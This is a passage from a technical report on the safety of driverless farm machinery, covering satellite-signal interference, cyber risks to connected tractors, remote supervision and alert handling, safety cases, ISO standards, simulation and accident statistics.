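Farms near the war in Ukraine and around the Baltic have had the most trouble. In a 2026 survey of Ukrainian farms that work almost 7% of the country's farmland, 89% of respondents named electronic warfare and satellite outages as the main obstacle to precision farming, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Українські аграрії називають РЕБ головним викликом точного землеробства*. Agriland's *Finnish farmers and foresters suffer GPS disruption* reports that tractor guidance in southeastern Finland has failed often enough to leave some land uncultivated, and that the farmers'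 union has received many complaints.

A Lithuanian case is closer to the danger a driverless tractor would pose. Kurier Wileński's *Bunt maszyn. Kosiarki uciekają z posiadłości. Rewolucja?* (2026) describes robot lawnmowers that lose their virtual boundaries under interference, then stop or set off in a random direction, and some have left the garden. The newspaper adds that farm machines with automatic steering have the same problem. A stray lawnmower is mostly a nuisance, but a 20-tonne tractor that strayed the same way could end up on a road.

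This interference is no longer rare. In Poland, 24tv.ua's *Дрони падають, кораблі сліпнуть* reports large-scale disturbances on about 70% of days in May and June 2026. Stations in Pomerania, in the north, recorded almost 90 hours of outages in July, or about one hour in eight. These figures cover satellite navigation in general, and a tractor's receiver may cope better than a phone's. Still, a manufacturer that sells driverless machines there should treat loss of position as a normal working condition.

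### When an outsider gets in

A jammer affects only the machines within its range, but someone who breaks into a manufacturer's servers or a dealer's account could reach every connected machine. The attacker would most likely want money, and could halt a fleet at harvest and demand a ransom. If 1,000 tractors like the one in the examples stood still for ten hours, about 190,000 hectares would go unworked. Morrison (2026), in *After the freezer hacks*, reports that experts consider food shortages from a single incident unlikely, but expect serious disruption if attackers strike during a critical period or hit technology that many farms share.

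An intruder would create more danger by moving the machines than by stopping them. They could shift a boundary on the map, restart a tractor while someone is clearing its implement, or send out altered software that makes the cameras less sensitive. A remote override that makes the machine ignore a detection, such as Sabanto's, would be especially dangerous if an intruder could use it.

Manufacturers can limit the harm by preventing remote commands from switching off the on-board protection, and by requiring a person at the machine to approve any change to it. Each heartbeat message should also carry a code that only the real remote control can produce. If an attacker could imitate the heartbeat, the tractor would keep going after the real control had stopped transmitting.

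ISO 24882 is meant to cover this. The draft, *Agricultural machinery, tractors, and earth-moving machinery* (ISO, 2025), sets out how manufacturers identify threats, rate their likelihood and impact, and choose protective measures. Its technical requirements cover secure updates, checks that software is genuine, control over who can use diagnostic tools, detection of unusual activity, and keeping systems available during an attack. DIN, the German standards body, says the standard applies from the first concept to decommissioning.

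Voting on the draft international standard for farm machinery cybersecurity closed in March 2026, and CEN's *prEN ISO 24882* (2025) lists July 2027 as the European publication date. Until then, buyers have no finished international standard to ask for, but they can ask the manufacturer to say who can send commands to their tractor and whether the switch on the machine overrides all those commands.

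## How well one person can supervise several machines from a distance

An autonomous tractor saves a farm little labour if it needs one person's full attention. It saves more when one person can supervise several machines, or do other work while one runs. That person has to notice an alert, understand it and respond in time, usually with much less information than a driver would have.

### In sight, on the farm or far away

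*Real-Time Sensory Information for Remote Supervision of Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, by Mann, Edet and colleagues, describes four places from which a person can supervise: the cab of another machine in the same field, the edge of the field, the farm office and somewhere off the farm. The supervisor can see the machine directly from the cab or the field edge. The table uses assumed distances of 200 m, 5 km and 25 km.

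| Supervisor | Sees | Hears | Can do | Time to reach the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In sight | The machine, the weather and most people nearby | Shouts and loud faults | Use a hand-held stop, warn people, inspect the machine | 2 minutes on foot |
| On the farm | What the cameras show | Nothing, unless the machine has a microphone | Pause the machine by phone, drive over, send a colleague | 8 minutes by pickup |
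| Far away | What the cameras show | Nothing, unless the machine has a microphone | Pause the machine by phone, call someone nearer | 30 minutes by car |

A supervisor driving another machine in the same field can respond fastest, but has to stop that machine to do so. Edet (2021), in *Design of an interface for remotely supervised autonomous agricultural sprayers*, compared the four options and judged supervision from close to the field the most viable. Someone there can also bring fuel, make repairs and clear a blocked cultivator, which staff in a distant operations centre cannot do. Mann and colleagues doubted that many farmers would pay an outside company to look after their machines, because farmers like to be self-sufficient and field work is urgent. John Deere and Carbon Robotics now employ people to review stops remotely, so some farmers accept part of this service.

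A microphone could pick up some of what the driver used to hear. Mann and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers recorded a combine harvesting canola and trained a small neural network on the sound. With long enough sound samples, the network could tell with 99% accuracy whether the engine was running alone, the combine was threshing, or it was threshing at 80% of capacity. All the recordings came from one crop under the same conditions, and none contained a failing bearing, so the result is only a first step towards detecting faults from sound.

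Live video helps less than most people expect. Farmers and designers both told the Manitoba researchers that they wanted it, but people supervising a simulated sprayer looked at it only 30% of the time. The video made them feel secure, but they typically noticed malfunctions from the gauges. A supervisor who feels reassured after glancing at a moving tractor on a phone may therefore have checked very little.

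### Attention during long quiet periods

People are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Supervising a tractor that works alone for eight hours at night is even duller, because there may be nothing to report the whole time.

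Mann and colleagues describe an experiment in which people supervised a simulated sprayer, either watching it continuously or playing a game at the same time. Those watching continuously responded faster to warnings, but most were visibly bored, yawning, blinking often and shifting in their seats. Other experiments with simulated farm machines used trials of about six or eight minutes, too short to show how performance declines over a night. The faster responses are therefore weak support for asking anyone to watch a screen for hours.

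A more realistic approach, which manufacturers already use, is to let supervisors do something else until a machine alerts them. This works for anything the driving system can detect. For conditions it cannot detect, such as an approaching storm, a short check of the weather and the video every half-hour is easier to sustain than constant watching. At one minute per machine, checking five machines would take a sixth of the supervisor's time.

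### Being called in without the picture

A driver who brakes for a child already knows where the tractor is, how fast it is going and who else is in the field, but a supervisor called away from other work has to find this out first. Psychologists use the term situation awareness for noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

*Assessment of Warning Modalities for Remotely Supervised Autonomous Agricultural Machines* (Ezeagba, 2025) measured how long people take to notice a machine fault. Twenty-five people sat in a tractor cab in a laboratory and searched the internet for answers to farming questions on one screen, while a simulated sprayer ran on another screen below. When the sprayer had a fault, they received a visual warning with either a sound or a vibration on the wrist, and pressed a button to show they had noticed.

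Participants took about 2.5 seconds on average to press a button acknowledging a warning. Eye-tracking data from 16 of them shows that they looked at the warning after only 0.4 to 0.5 seconds, so most of the delay came after that. A tractor at 12 mph travels 13 m in 2.5 seconds, which is further than it needs to stop on dry ground when its own sensors detect the danger. The participants did not have to work out what was wrong or what to do about it. They were also 18 to 35 years old, awake and expecting warnings.

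Newcastle University (2024) reports that remote drivers of highly automated road vehicles took 4.2 seconds longer to make critical decisions if they were disengaged when they had to step in. A tractor at 12 mph would travel another 22 m in that time. The remote drivers were at a workstation designed for controlling a vehicle, whereas a farmer supervising by phone may be asleep.

### Alerts that usually turn out to be nothing

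In 1995, the psychologist James Bliss and colleagues measured the cry-wolf effect by giving people alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time while they worked on another task. Most participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were genuine. When three-quarters of the alarms were false, they ignored about three-quarters of all alarms, including some genuine ones.

A supervisor who gets 150 false stops for every real one has even more reason to ignore alerts. Ignoring an alarm in the laboratory meant doing nothing, but a supervisor on a farm is more likely to dismiss an alert by pressing "resume", which sets a heavy machine in motion.

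Experiments on supervising farm machines have so far left this problem out. Ezeagba's participants received warnings only when the sprayer had a fault. *Examining Audio Communication Mechanisms for Supervising Fleets of Agricultural Robots* (Kamboj, Ji and Driggs-Campbell, 2022) also used only genuine failures. A useful experiment would run for several hours, make nearly all the stops false and include one picture of a person half hidden by the implement. The share of supervisors who pressed "resume" despite the person in the picture would be more informative than reaction times.

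### How many machines one person can manage

Kamboj and colleagues had 13 people each supervise five simulated robots while solving word-search puzzles. The robots broke down 15 times in about eight minutes. The participants coped, but the robot identified each failure, and every failure had one of three fixed remedies, such as "navigate around". This suggests that people can deal quickly with a stream of simple problems. It is weak evidence of how well they would check whether a colleague is standing behind a cultivator, which takes minutes if done properly.

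If each machine sends one alert every 30 minutes and the supervisor needs 3 minutes to handle it, each machine takes up 10% of the supervisor's time. Five machines take up 50%, and eight take up 80%. With five machines, an alert arrives every six minutes on average.

Eight machines leave a fifth of the supervisor's time free, but alerts arrive irregularly, and some come while the supervisor is still dealing with another. The simplest model of a queue gives the average wait before the supervisor starts on an alert:

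mean wait = handling time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

For five machines this is 3 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 3 minutes. For eight it is 3 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 12 minutes.

| Machines | Busy share | Mean wait | Alerts that wait more than 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 45 seconds | Almost none |
| 5 | 50% | 3 minutes | 0.3% |
| 8 | 80% | 12 minutes | 11% |
| 9 | 90% | 27 minutes | 33% |
| 10 | 100% | Grows without limit | Nearly all, eventually |

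As one person supervises more machines, the time each alert waits for a response rises slowly at first and then very steeply. If a farm that runs five machines comfortably adds three more, alerts could wait four times as long.

Some of the model's simplifications exaggerate the waits. It assumes that alerts keep arriving at the same rate even when machines are stopped, but a stopped machine sends no new ones. If the 30 minutes between a machine's alerts include only its working time, the mean waits fall to about 1.4 minutes for five machines and 3.3 minutes for eight. The model also assumes that handling times vary a lot. If every alert took exactly 3 minutes to handle, the original waits of 3 and 12 minutes would halve.

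Other simplifications make the waits look too short. The model treats alerts as independent, but a dust storm or a lost correction signal can stop every machine at once. If all eight machines send alerts at the same time, the last one waits 21 minutes. The model also assumes that the supervisor does nothing else, never gets tired and, most importantly, can handle every alert remotely.

Suppose instead that one alert in ten requires a visit, with five minutes of work at the machine. If the supervisor is at the edge of the field, 200 m away, the average handling time rises to 3.6 minutes, and five machines take up 61% of the supervisor's time. If the supervisor is on the farm, 5 km away, they take up 78%. At 25 km, a visit takes 65 minutes including the drive both ways, the average handling time reaches 9.2 minutes, and five machines would need 153% of the supervisor's time. A supervisor that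 far away can manage at most three machines, with almost no time to spare, or needs a colleague near the field to make the visits.

The best way to let one person supervise more machines is to reduce how often the machines send alerts. If each of the eight machines sent an alert once an hour instead of every half-hour, alerts would take up 40% of the supervisor's time and the average wait would fall from 12 minutes to 2. Detection software that causes fewer false stops would therefore help the supervisor more than a faster app would.

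### Which dangers can wait for a person

A supervisor can be responsible for a danger only if the machine stays safe until that person responds. The average wait is a poor guide to how long a response might take, because in the simple model with eight machines, one alert in nine waits more than half an hour. The table compares the time available to respond in some of the dangerous conditions described earlier.

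| Danger | Time available | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor rears over its back axle | Under a second | Driving system |
| Person steps out 10 m ahead of a tractor at 12 mph | 2 seconds | Driving system |
| Boundary 50 m ahead at 12 mph | 9 seconds | Driving system |
| Fire in dry stubble | A minute or two | Driving system moves the machine to bare soil; supervisor calls the fire service |
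| Thunderstorm forecast | An hour or more | Supervisor |
| Machine stopped in front of a fallen branch | As long as necessary | Supervisor |

Fire is the hardest case because it needs both. In a strong wind, a fire could spread more than a kilometre while its alert waits 12 minutes behind routine stops. The app should put fire alerts at the front of the queue and call a second person if the supervisor has not answered within a minute.

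A stopped machine can also become dangerous while it waits, so the driving system has to keep scanning and send a new alert if the situation changes. Otherwise the supervisor may act on information that is 12 minutes old.

### What a good alert contains

An alert should let the supervisor understand the machine's situation within a few seconds. For example, it could read: "Tractor 2 stopped. Possible person 9 m ahead, left side. Cultivator still raised. Picture 1 second old." This gives the machine, the cause, the location and the machine's state, and the picture's age helps the supervisor judge how far to trust it. The alert should also include what the machine will do if nobody answers. After contact with a power line, the most important part of the alert would be an instruction to stay away.

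Short spoken phrases work better than full sentences. Kamboj and colleagues compared phrases such as "Error at red" with complete sentences, coded sounds and silence. On a seven-point scale, participants rated phrases 6.5 for ease of diagnosing and fixing errors, compared with 5.9 for sentences and 3.9 for no sound, and they considered phrases the least overwhelming. They found slightly more words in word puzzles when they heard phrases than with the other methods, but that difference could easily be due to chance. All 13 participants were affiliated with a university, and Kamboj and colleagues suggest recruiting farmers for future studies.

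The evidence is inconsistent on whether to add sound or vibration to the visual warning. Edet recommended a visual warning with vibration for supervisors who can hear a tractor. In that experiment, the advantage was statistically clear only with tractor noise in the background. Ezeagba, Glazebrook and Mann (2025) prefer the same combination in *Perception of bimodal warning cues during remote supervision of autonomous agricultural machines*, the journal version of the experiment with 25 people, but found a significant advantage only in quiet surroundings. According to Ezeagba's thesis, the difference averaged only about 35 milliseconds, in which time a tractor at 12 mph moves 19 cm. In a later experiment in the thesis, people without farming experience responded faster to a visual warning with sound.

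Manufacturers could reasonably offer all three signals and let the supervisor choose. Vibration is useful in a noisy combine cab if the phone or wristband touches the body, but someone asleep across the room from the device needs a loud sound.

Too many notifications would make the important ones easy to miss. In a survey that Mann and colleagues summarise, at least three-quarters of respondents from the farming community considered it very useful to have warnings about obstacles, breakdowns, blocked nozzles, loss of the satellite signal and unexpected shutdowns. Fewer wanted warnings about falling fuel or a changed route. The app could list fuel and route updates for the supervisor to read later, and interrupt only for a danger or a stopped machine.

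When the driving system detects something, the alert should mark it in the picture. Mann and colleagues describe an early tractor-supervision design that showed which part of the image the software had classified as an obstacle. The mark saves time, but it can draw the supervisor's eyes away from the rest of the picture. If the software has marked a weed in front of the tractor and missed a child beside it, a supervisor who checks only the weed will clear the tractor to move. The app should therefore also show the unmarked views from the other sides.

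### Pressing "resume" on a poor picture

Pressing "resume" is dangerous if the picture is too old or too coarse to show a person. University of Manitoba researchers measured the delay by mounting a camera on a riding mower and sending video over distances of 200 to 600 m, by mobile network and by radio, at four places near Winnipeg. The delay was below 0.3 seconds in most cases, but it reached 86 seconds at one place with poor mobile coverage. A person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 129 m in that time, so someone who isn't in the picture could already have reached the implement.

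The picture may also be too coarse. The lowest resolution in those trials had 480 lines. If the camera's view covers 60 degrees from top to bottom, a person lying on the ground 17 m away, about 25 cm high, fills only seven of those lines, and compression can blur the person into the stubble. Higher resolution would help, but in the trials it also increased the delay, so a weak connection forces a choice between a sharp picture and a recent one. While the tractor stands still, the app can avoid this choice by sending a few sharp photographs, each marked with its time, instead of continuous video.

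The camera angle also affects what a supervisor can see. Mann and colleagues recommend pointing forward cameras 30 degrees below the horizontal, because people in their trials preferred that angle and found it easiest for spotting frisbees on the soil. If the camera is 1.5 m above the ground, the picture is then centred on a spot only 2.6 m ahead. This suits checking the ground just in front of the machine, but someone walking towards it from 40 m away would appear small and near the top edge of the picture.

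The "resume" button would be safer if the app disabled it whenever any picture is more than two seconds old or any camera is missing. This would go further than Sabanto's rule about the front camera. The app could also show which way the machine will move first, so the supervisor knows which side to check most carefully.

The app should also offer a "can't tell" button that keeps the machine stopped and asks someone nearby to look. If the only choices are "resume" and "cancel the job", a tired supervisor with rain on the way has a strong reason to decide that a vague shape is a weed. The app should store the pictures with the decision, partly because people tend to blame whoever pressed the button, even if the pictures could not have shown the danger.

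### California's rules for driverless road vehicles

Driverless taxi companies also rely on remote staff, and California tightened its rules for these companies in 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, the state adopted the new regulations on 28 April, and the emergency response provisions took effect on 1 July. A hearing paper from the California State Assembly lists remote operation among the subjects the regulations cover.

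Companies that run driverless vehicles in California must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Local officials can also send an electronic order to clear driverless vehicles from an emergency area. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* adds that the vehicles must leave within two minutes, and that companies must give first responders a way to override a vehicle manually.

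The rule allows 30 seconds to answer a call, which is too slow to prevent a collision but useful after the vehicle has stopped, for instance when a firefighter needs to know whether it is about to move. A farm supervisor would often miss this target. In the simple queue model, someone supervising five machines starts on only 54% of alerts within 30 seconds, and someone supervising eight starts on 23%. A taxi company can employ people to answer calls at any hour, but on a farm, the person who should answer may be busy repairing a combine.

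Farms could still adopt parts of these rules. A phone number painted on each side of the tractor would let a walker or firefighter reach someone, as long as the call interrupts routine alerts and goes to a second person if the supervisor doesn't answer. A clearly marked stop switch on the machine would work even if nobody answered.

The two-minute rule is harder to apply to tractors. A taxi can turn into another street, but a field may have only one gate, leading to the road the fire engines are using. The tractor should therefore usually wait on bare soil instead of leaving.

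Remote staff also need to understand what they supervise. Dave Cortese, a California state senator, wants remote operators to understand the state's laws as well as a human driver would (NBC Palm Springs, 2026). Someone who authorizes tractors to restart needs to know less about traffic law and more about farm work, such as how people unblock an implement.

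## Testing and proving that a machine is safe enough

Anyone who buys a driverless tractor relies on the manufacturer's claim that it is safe to leave alone. A safety case sets out the argument and evidence for that claim in one stated use. Engineers first list the hazards and work out what could cause each one. They then decide how reliable the protection must be, test it, and explain why the results support the claim.

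A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. After a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that the engineers who wrote its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe and had missed the fire hazard.

### From a hazard to a required level

The first list of hazards comes from people who know the machine, from past accidents and from standards. For obstacle sensors, engineers can start with the causes of detection errors listed in ISO 18497-2 (ISO, 2024).

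A fault tree puts one hazard at the top, such as "tractor hits a person", and works down to the events that could lead to it. If either of two events can cause the hazard alone, an OR gate joins them and their probabilities roughly add. If both must happen, an AND gate joins them and their probabilities multiply, as long as the events are independent. Suppose the sensors miss one person in 100 and the brakes fail once in 10,000 stops. Either failure is enough, so the tractor fails to stop for about 1.01% of people. Halving the brake failure rate would only lower this to 1.005%, so the manufacturer should spend its money on the sensors.

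The next step is to decide how reliable each protective function must be. In ISO 25119-2, which covers safety-related control systems on farm machines, ISO (2019) asks engineers to imagine that the function has failed and to classify the result in three ways:

- **Severity** runs from S0, damage to property only, to S3, injuries that the victim may not survive.
- **Exposure** runs from E0, perhaps once in a lifetime, to E4, almost every time the machine works.
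- **Avoidance** runs from C0, where people easily escape harm, to C3, where they generally cannot.

Together, these classes determine the required performance level, from a to e, with e the most demanding. If the risk is low enough, ordinary quality management is sufficient.

If a tractor moving at 12 mph fails to stop for someone in its path, the severity is S3. If a person steps into its path once in 50 shifts and the tractor works 70 shifts a year, this happens 1.4 times a year, which makes the exposure E2 by frequency. If the person is in the path for 30 seconds each time and shifts last eight hours, that is 0.002% of the working time, which makes the exposure E0 by duration. The standard requires engineers to use the higher class, so E2 applies. In an orchard full of pickers, the exposure for the same tractor would be E4. Avoidance is C2 if more than 90% of people would get out of the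 way, but C3 for a small child or someone asleep.

The required level therefore depends on both where the tractor works and how it is built. A manufacturer has to design for the most demanding use it allows, or exclude that use from the operational design domain.

Removing the driver can also raise the level. If the steering fails, a driver in the seat can often brake before anyone is hurt. Without a driver, a failure that engineers once put in C1 may move to C3. A company that fits a driverless kit to an existing tractor should therefore not assume that the original steering and brakes are still reliable enough.

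ISO 25119-2 leaves the choice of performance level to the manufacturer unless a standard for that type of machine specifies one. It also covers only malfunctions, so even a tractor with a level e control system could run over someone whom a working camera did not detect.

### A preliminary safety case for a combine harvester

Daniella Tola and Peter Gorm Larsen of Aarhus University applied these steps to an imagined driverless combine in a paper in *Proceedings of the 18th International Overture Workshop* (edited by Fitzgerald, Oda and Macedo, 2021). They wrote a preliminary safety case, the first and least detailed of three versions. Engineers prepare this version while they can still change the design cheaply.

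An engineer at AGCO helped the researchers identify hazards, including collision, fire and grain contamination, which can happen when a combine runs over an animal. Collision and fire carried the highest risk. The researchers set fire aside because its main remedy is mechanical, such as isolating hot surfaces, and is harder to simulate. That is reasonable in a demonstration, but a finished safety case would need evidence on fire too.

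Tola and Larsen used a fault tree to trace a collision to an obscured camera or a weakened lidar, and those faults to heavy rain or dense fog. They then turned these causes into claims that the combine can tolerate heavy rain, dense fog and inaccurate sensor readings. They drew each claim, argument and piece of evidence as a box in a diagram, so that a claim without evidence is easy to spot.

They tested the claims by co-simulation, in which separate models of the vehicle, its steering, its sensors and its surroundings run together and exchange data. One model represented the camera, lidar and radar as a ring around the combine. The combine could detect obstacles only between the ring's inner and outer edges. Rain and fog moved the outer edge in to 2 m, and inaccurate readings moved the inner edge out from 0.5 m to 1 m. A safety controller stopped the combine when a detected obstacle came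 within its braking distance.

The 12 simulated runs covered every combination of two obstacle maps, three speeds and two kinds of sensor trouble. The combine stopped in time in the rain and fog runs, but ran over obstacles in several of the runs with inaccurate sensors. Tola and Larsen therefore left the third claim without evidence. They also left the box for a validated model open, because nobody had compared the simulation with a real combine, and the successful runs do not count as evidence until someone does.

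The fastest simulated runs were at 3 m/s. If a combine detects an obstacle 2 m ahead at that speed and takes half a second to react, it has 0.5 m left to brake. To stop in that distance, it would have to decelerate at 9 m/s², which is close to the limit for a car on dry tarmac and more than four times the rate assumed for a tractor on firm soil in the earlier examples. The simulated vehicle did stop, so it must have reacted faster or braked harder than a real combine probably could. Its movement was based on a ready-made example model, not on measurements of a combine.

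### A strawberry robot at the end of a row

*Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* quantifies the row-change hazard mentioned earlier. The robot drives through polytunnels at night and treats strawberry plants with ultraviolet light. If it first detects an approaching worker at less than 3.6 m, it switches off the light too late to prevent an injury. An earlier hazard study rated the severity of this failure as critical and its likelihood as probable.

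The model has three parts, which all advance with the ticks of a clock:

- **The person** is out of range, in the green zone (more than 7 m from the robot), in the yellow zone (3 to 7 m) or in the red zone (under 3 m).
- **The robot** is treating a row, changing rows or paused. It spends ten times as long in the rows as between them.
- **The detection system** has found nobody, found a person in the green zone or found one in the yellow zone. Either detection makes the robot pause.

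The model counts an injury if the person is in the red zone while the robot is changing rows. A program called PRISM calculates the probability of this from all the possible sequences of events, including rare ones that a limited number of random trials might miss. But the calculation leaves out any event that the model does not contain.

The researchers varied how readily people approach. A determined person always moves closer. Someone who knows the risk has a 50% chance of entering the green zone, then a 50% chance of continuing to the yellow zone and a 30% chance of continuing to the red, so the chance of walking straight into the red zone is 7.5%. For someone less aware of the risk, the chances are 70%, 70% and 50%, or 24.5% overall.

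They also compared three detection systems:

| Detection system | Detects a person in the green zone | Detects a person in the yellow zone | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or broken | 0% | 0% | None |
| Normal | 40% | 70% | About 10 times |
| High-performance | 99% | 99% | About 100 times |

The probability of injury was above 10% without a working detection system and above 1% with the normal one. Making people more aware of the danger also reduced the risk, but not to a tolerable level. Of the changes the researchers tried, better detection reduced it the most.

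They chose the input probabilities themselves, so the result is useful for comparing designs but does not predict how many workers will get hurt. The model also assumes that missing a person in one zone does not make the system more likely to miss them in the next, so a system that misses 1% of people in each zone would miss the same person in both only once in 10,000 approaches. In a real tunnel, plants that hide someone at 8 m may still hide them at 4 m, which would make missing them in both zones more likely. But the model is cautious in counting an injury as soon as the person enters the red zone, because the harm from ultraviolet light depends on how long the exposure lasts.

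The paper equates the two reductions with safety integrity levels 1 and 2 from IEC 61508, a general standard for functional safety. Those levels also have requirements for system design and fault handling, so a detector does not reach level 2 just by finding 99% of people.

Switching off or covering the lamps before the robot leaves a row might protect people better than any of the detection systems. The robot has no plants to treat between the rows, and a person who appeared unexpectedly at the end of a row would face no ultraviolet light. Some lamps need time to warm up again, which would slow the work.

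### What ISO 18497-4 requires

Verification checks whether a machine meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specification and the tests were suitable. ISO 18497-4 (ISO, 2024) lists five verification methods. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Method | What engineers do | Example on a tractor |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Look and listen without special equipment | Check that the horn sounds before the tractor moves |
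| Measurement | Compare a physical value with its limit | Measure the angle of each camera |
| Test | Run the machine in normal and abnormal conditions | Unplug a camera while the tractor is working |
| Simulation | Try out functions on a virtual machine | Make a child run out from behind a trailer |
| Analysis | Study the design and the other results | Draw a fault tree for a collision |

The standard sets the minimum checks for each protective measure. Manufacturers must use both tests and simulation to check the measures that guard against missed, late and wrong detections. For the instructions and warnings that come with the machine, inspection and analysis are enough. A manufacturer can therefore meet the minimum without testing whether farmers understand the warnings.

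To validate the machine, the manufacturer evaluates whether its tests, simulations and analyses were appropriate and whether the risk has fallen as intended. It also checks the information for users and the performance level of the control systems, under either ISO 25119 or ISO 13849.

ISO 18497-4 is a sensible checklist, but like the standard for obstacle protection, it sets no pass mark. Its verification and validation clause does not specify a number of trials or require anyone outside the company to check the results, and its example test procedures are only for information. ISO also left out the six levels of automation used for cars because farm machines vary too much, so a "level 4" label on a tractor does not refer to anything in this standard.

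*Safety Stopping and Collision Avoidance Test Procedure v1.2* (2025), a British procedure written for the Agri-Robotics Regulatory Network (ARRNet), describes a practical test. A robot drives itself at about 0.5 to 1.0 m/s towards a single obstacle, such as a trolley or a cardboard box, and records what happens. The obstacle stands still or moves sideways at up to 1 m/s.

This is a good first test for a small robot, and a workshop could repeat it after every software update. It is much too easy for a large tractor, which at 12 mph drives more than five times as fast and needs almost 10 m to stop. A child can also run much faster than 1 m/s. KAN (2025), a German body that represents occupational safety when standards are written, insists that machines detect third parties as well as workers, particularly children and people with impaired abilities. A box 40 cm high may be as tall as a crawling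 child, but its shape, warmth and movement are different.

### What simulation can and cannot show

Simulation can cover far more situations than field tests. If engineers try five values for each of ten conditions, such as speed, slope and fog, they have almost 9.8 million combinations to test. A computer would take 113 days at one second per combination, while field tests would take 93 years at five minutes each. Simulation also lets engineers test how a tractor responds to a child in its path without endangering anyone.

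However, engineers have to know that the simulated machine behaves like the real one. Another paper in the workshop proceedings describes an attempt to match a model of Robotti, a Danish field robot, to recordings of its movements. The researchers tried 125 combinations of mass, friction and tyre stiffness in each of 12 manoeuvres, 1,500 runs in all. The best overall match had the lowest mass and friction and the highest stiffness they tried. Because these values are all at the edge of the tested ranges, better ones may lie outside them, or the model may be missing something.

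The model's accuracy also varied between manoeuvres. With those values, it reproduced some gradual changes of speed almost as well as with the best combination, but in one weaving manoeuvre its error was about two and a half times the smallest the researchers had achieved. Engineers who check a model mostly in straight lines could therefore misjudge how a tractor behaves when it swerves.

Rare conditions are harder still, because engineers may have no recordings for comparison. The combine model represented fog only as a shorter sensor range. Real fog can also return false echoes or cover a lens with droplets, and running the model more times would have provided no evidence about either problem.

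Failed runs are more useful at this stage than successful ones. When the simulated combine ran over obstacles that were too close for its sensors, Tola and Larsen learned where the design needed attention, even though their model was rough. Engineers can then recreate that situation in a field with a dummy. If the real machine also fails, they have found a fault before anyone is hurt. If it stops, they know the model was inaccurate in that situation.

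### What 1,300 hours without an accident prove

Monarch Tractor, a Californian maker of electric tractors that can work without a driver, reported over 1,300 hours without an accident by 2022, in a trial that California had permitted. A fairly dangerous machine could also run that long without an accident by luck.

If accidents happen independently at a constant rate, the chance of having none is:

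chance of no accidents = e^(−accident rate × hours)

A tractor that had an accident every 1,000 hours on average would still have a 27% chance of completing 1,300 hours without one. To find out which rates the record rules out, statisticians usually ask how high the rate could be before a clean record had only a 5% chance. The answer is very close to:

highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ accident-free hours

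This is called the rule of three. For 1,300 hours, the limit is one accident per 433 hours, or more than one a year for many tractors. The next table applies the rule to stricter claims, assuming a fleet of 100 tractors that each work alone for 1,000 hours a year.

| Claim | Accident-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one accident per 430 hours | 1,300 | 5 days |
| Less than one per 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 4 months |
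| Less than one per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 3 years |
| Less than one per 10 million hours | 30 million | 300 years |

The last row is roughly the death rate at work in American farming, forestry and fishing, about 20 a year per 100,000 full-time workers. No manufacturer can show by accident-free driving alone that its tractor kills people less often than that.

The fleet could easily miss even the three-year target. If one accident happens along the way, the fleet needs about 474,000 hours instead of 300,000 to support the same claim. A major software update may also make the earlier hours irrelevant, because they were recorded with the old driving system.

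Monarch's hours have a more basic weakness. No workers were in those fields, so even a tractor with bad sensors could not have hit one. The record provides evidence about risks such as the tractor leaving its zone or catching fire, but almost no evidence about whether it would stop for a person.

Counting encounters is more informative than counting hours. If someone steps into a tractor's path once in 50 eight-hour shifts, 300,000 hours contain only 750 encounters. Engineers could stage 3,000 with a dummy in 100 hours, at two minutes each. If the tractor stopped every time, the rule of three would put its miss rate below one in 1,000. With one real encounter every 400 hours, that suggests missed detections would cause fewer than one collision per 400,000 hours. The result holds only for the postures, crops and weather tested, and only if real encounters are no more frequent than assumed,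 but it is much better evidence of safety around people than 1,300 hours in empty fields.

### The missing accident record

Once machines are on sale, accident records should show whether the tests were good enough. In 2025, John Shutske, a farm-safety specialist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and his colleagues pointed out that such data are lacking for autonomous farm machines. They proposed recording near misses, which are events that could have injured someone but did not.

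Few machines are in use, which is part of the problem, but the reporting system would miss many accidents anyway. The main American survey of workplace injuries leaves out farms with fewer than 11 employees, which is most farms. It would also leave out an injured walker or farmer's child, since neither is an employee. Companies that test driverless cars on American roads must report crashes to the federal government, but that rule does not apply to a tractor in a field.

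Near misses happen more often than injuries, so they can reveal a problem sooner. A useful record would include the machine and software version, the weather and crop, what the person was doing, and how far away they were when the tractor detected them. It would also need the total hours worked, because ten near misses in 1,000 hours are alarming, while ten in a million hours may be a good result.

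The driving system can record much of this whenever it makes a protective stop. It cannot record the most important near misses, in which it never detected the person. Only the person who jumped out of the way, or a witness, knows about those. A reporting scheme therefore needs a way for workers and passers-by to report near misses, and they could also use the phone number on the side of the tractor for this.

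People also need to feel safe reporting incidents. A farmer may fear a claim for damages, and a manufacturer may not want competitors to see its failures. American aviation has dealt with a similar problem since 1976 by having pilots send confidential reports to NASA, which does not punish them and publishes the reports without names. A university or farm-safety body could do the same for tractors. Manufacturers would still have to supply their machines' working hours, or nobody could calculate incident rates from the reports.

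### What driverless mining trucks add

Mines have used driverless haul trucks commercially since 2008, and by industry counts the worldwide fleet exceeded 2,000 in 2024. Many work in Australia, and a large one can weigh over 300 tonnes when loaded. Caterpillar claims that its trucks have driven well over 100 million km without an injury that kept someone off work. At an average of 25 km/h, that is at least 4 million hours, about 3,000 times Monarch's total. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of one such injury per 1.3 million hours. Although the claim comes from the company that sells the trucks, they have driven enough for the record to be useful evidence.

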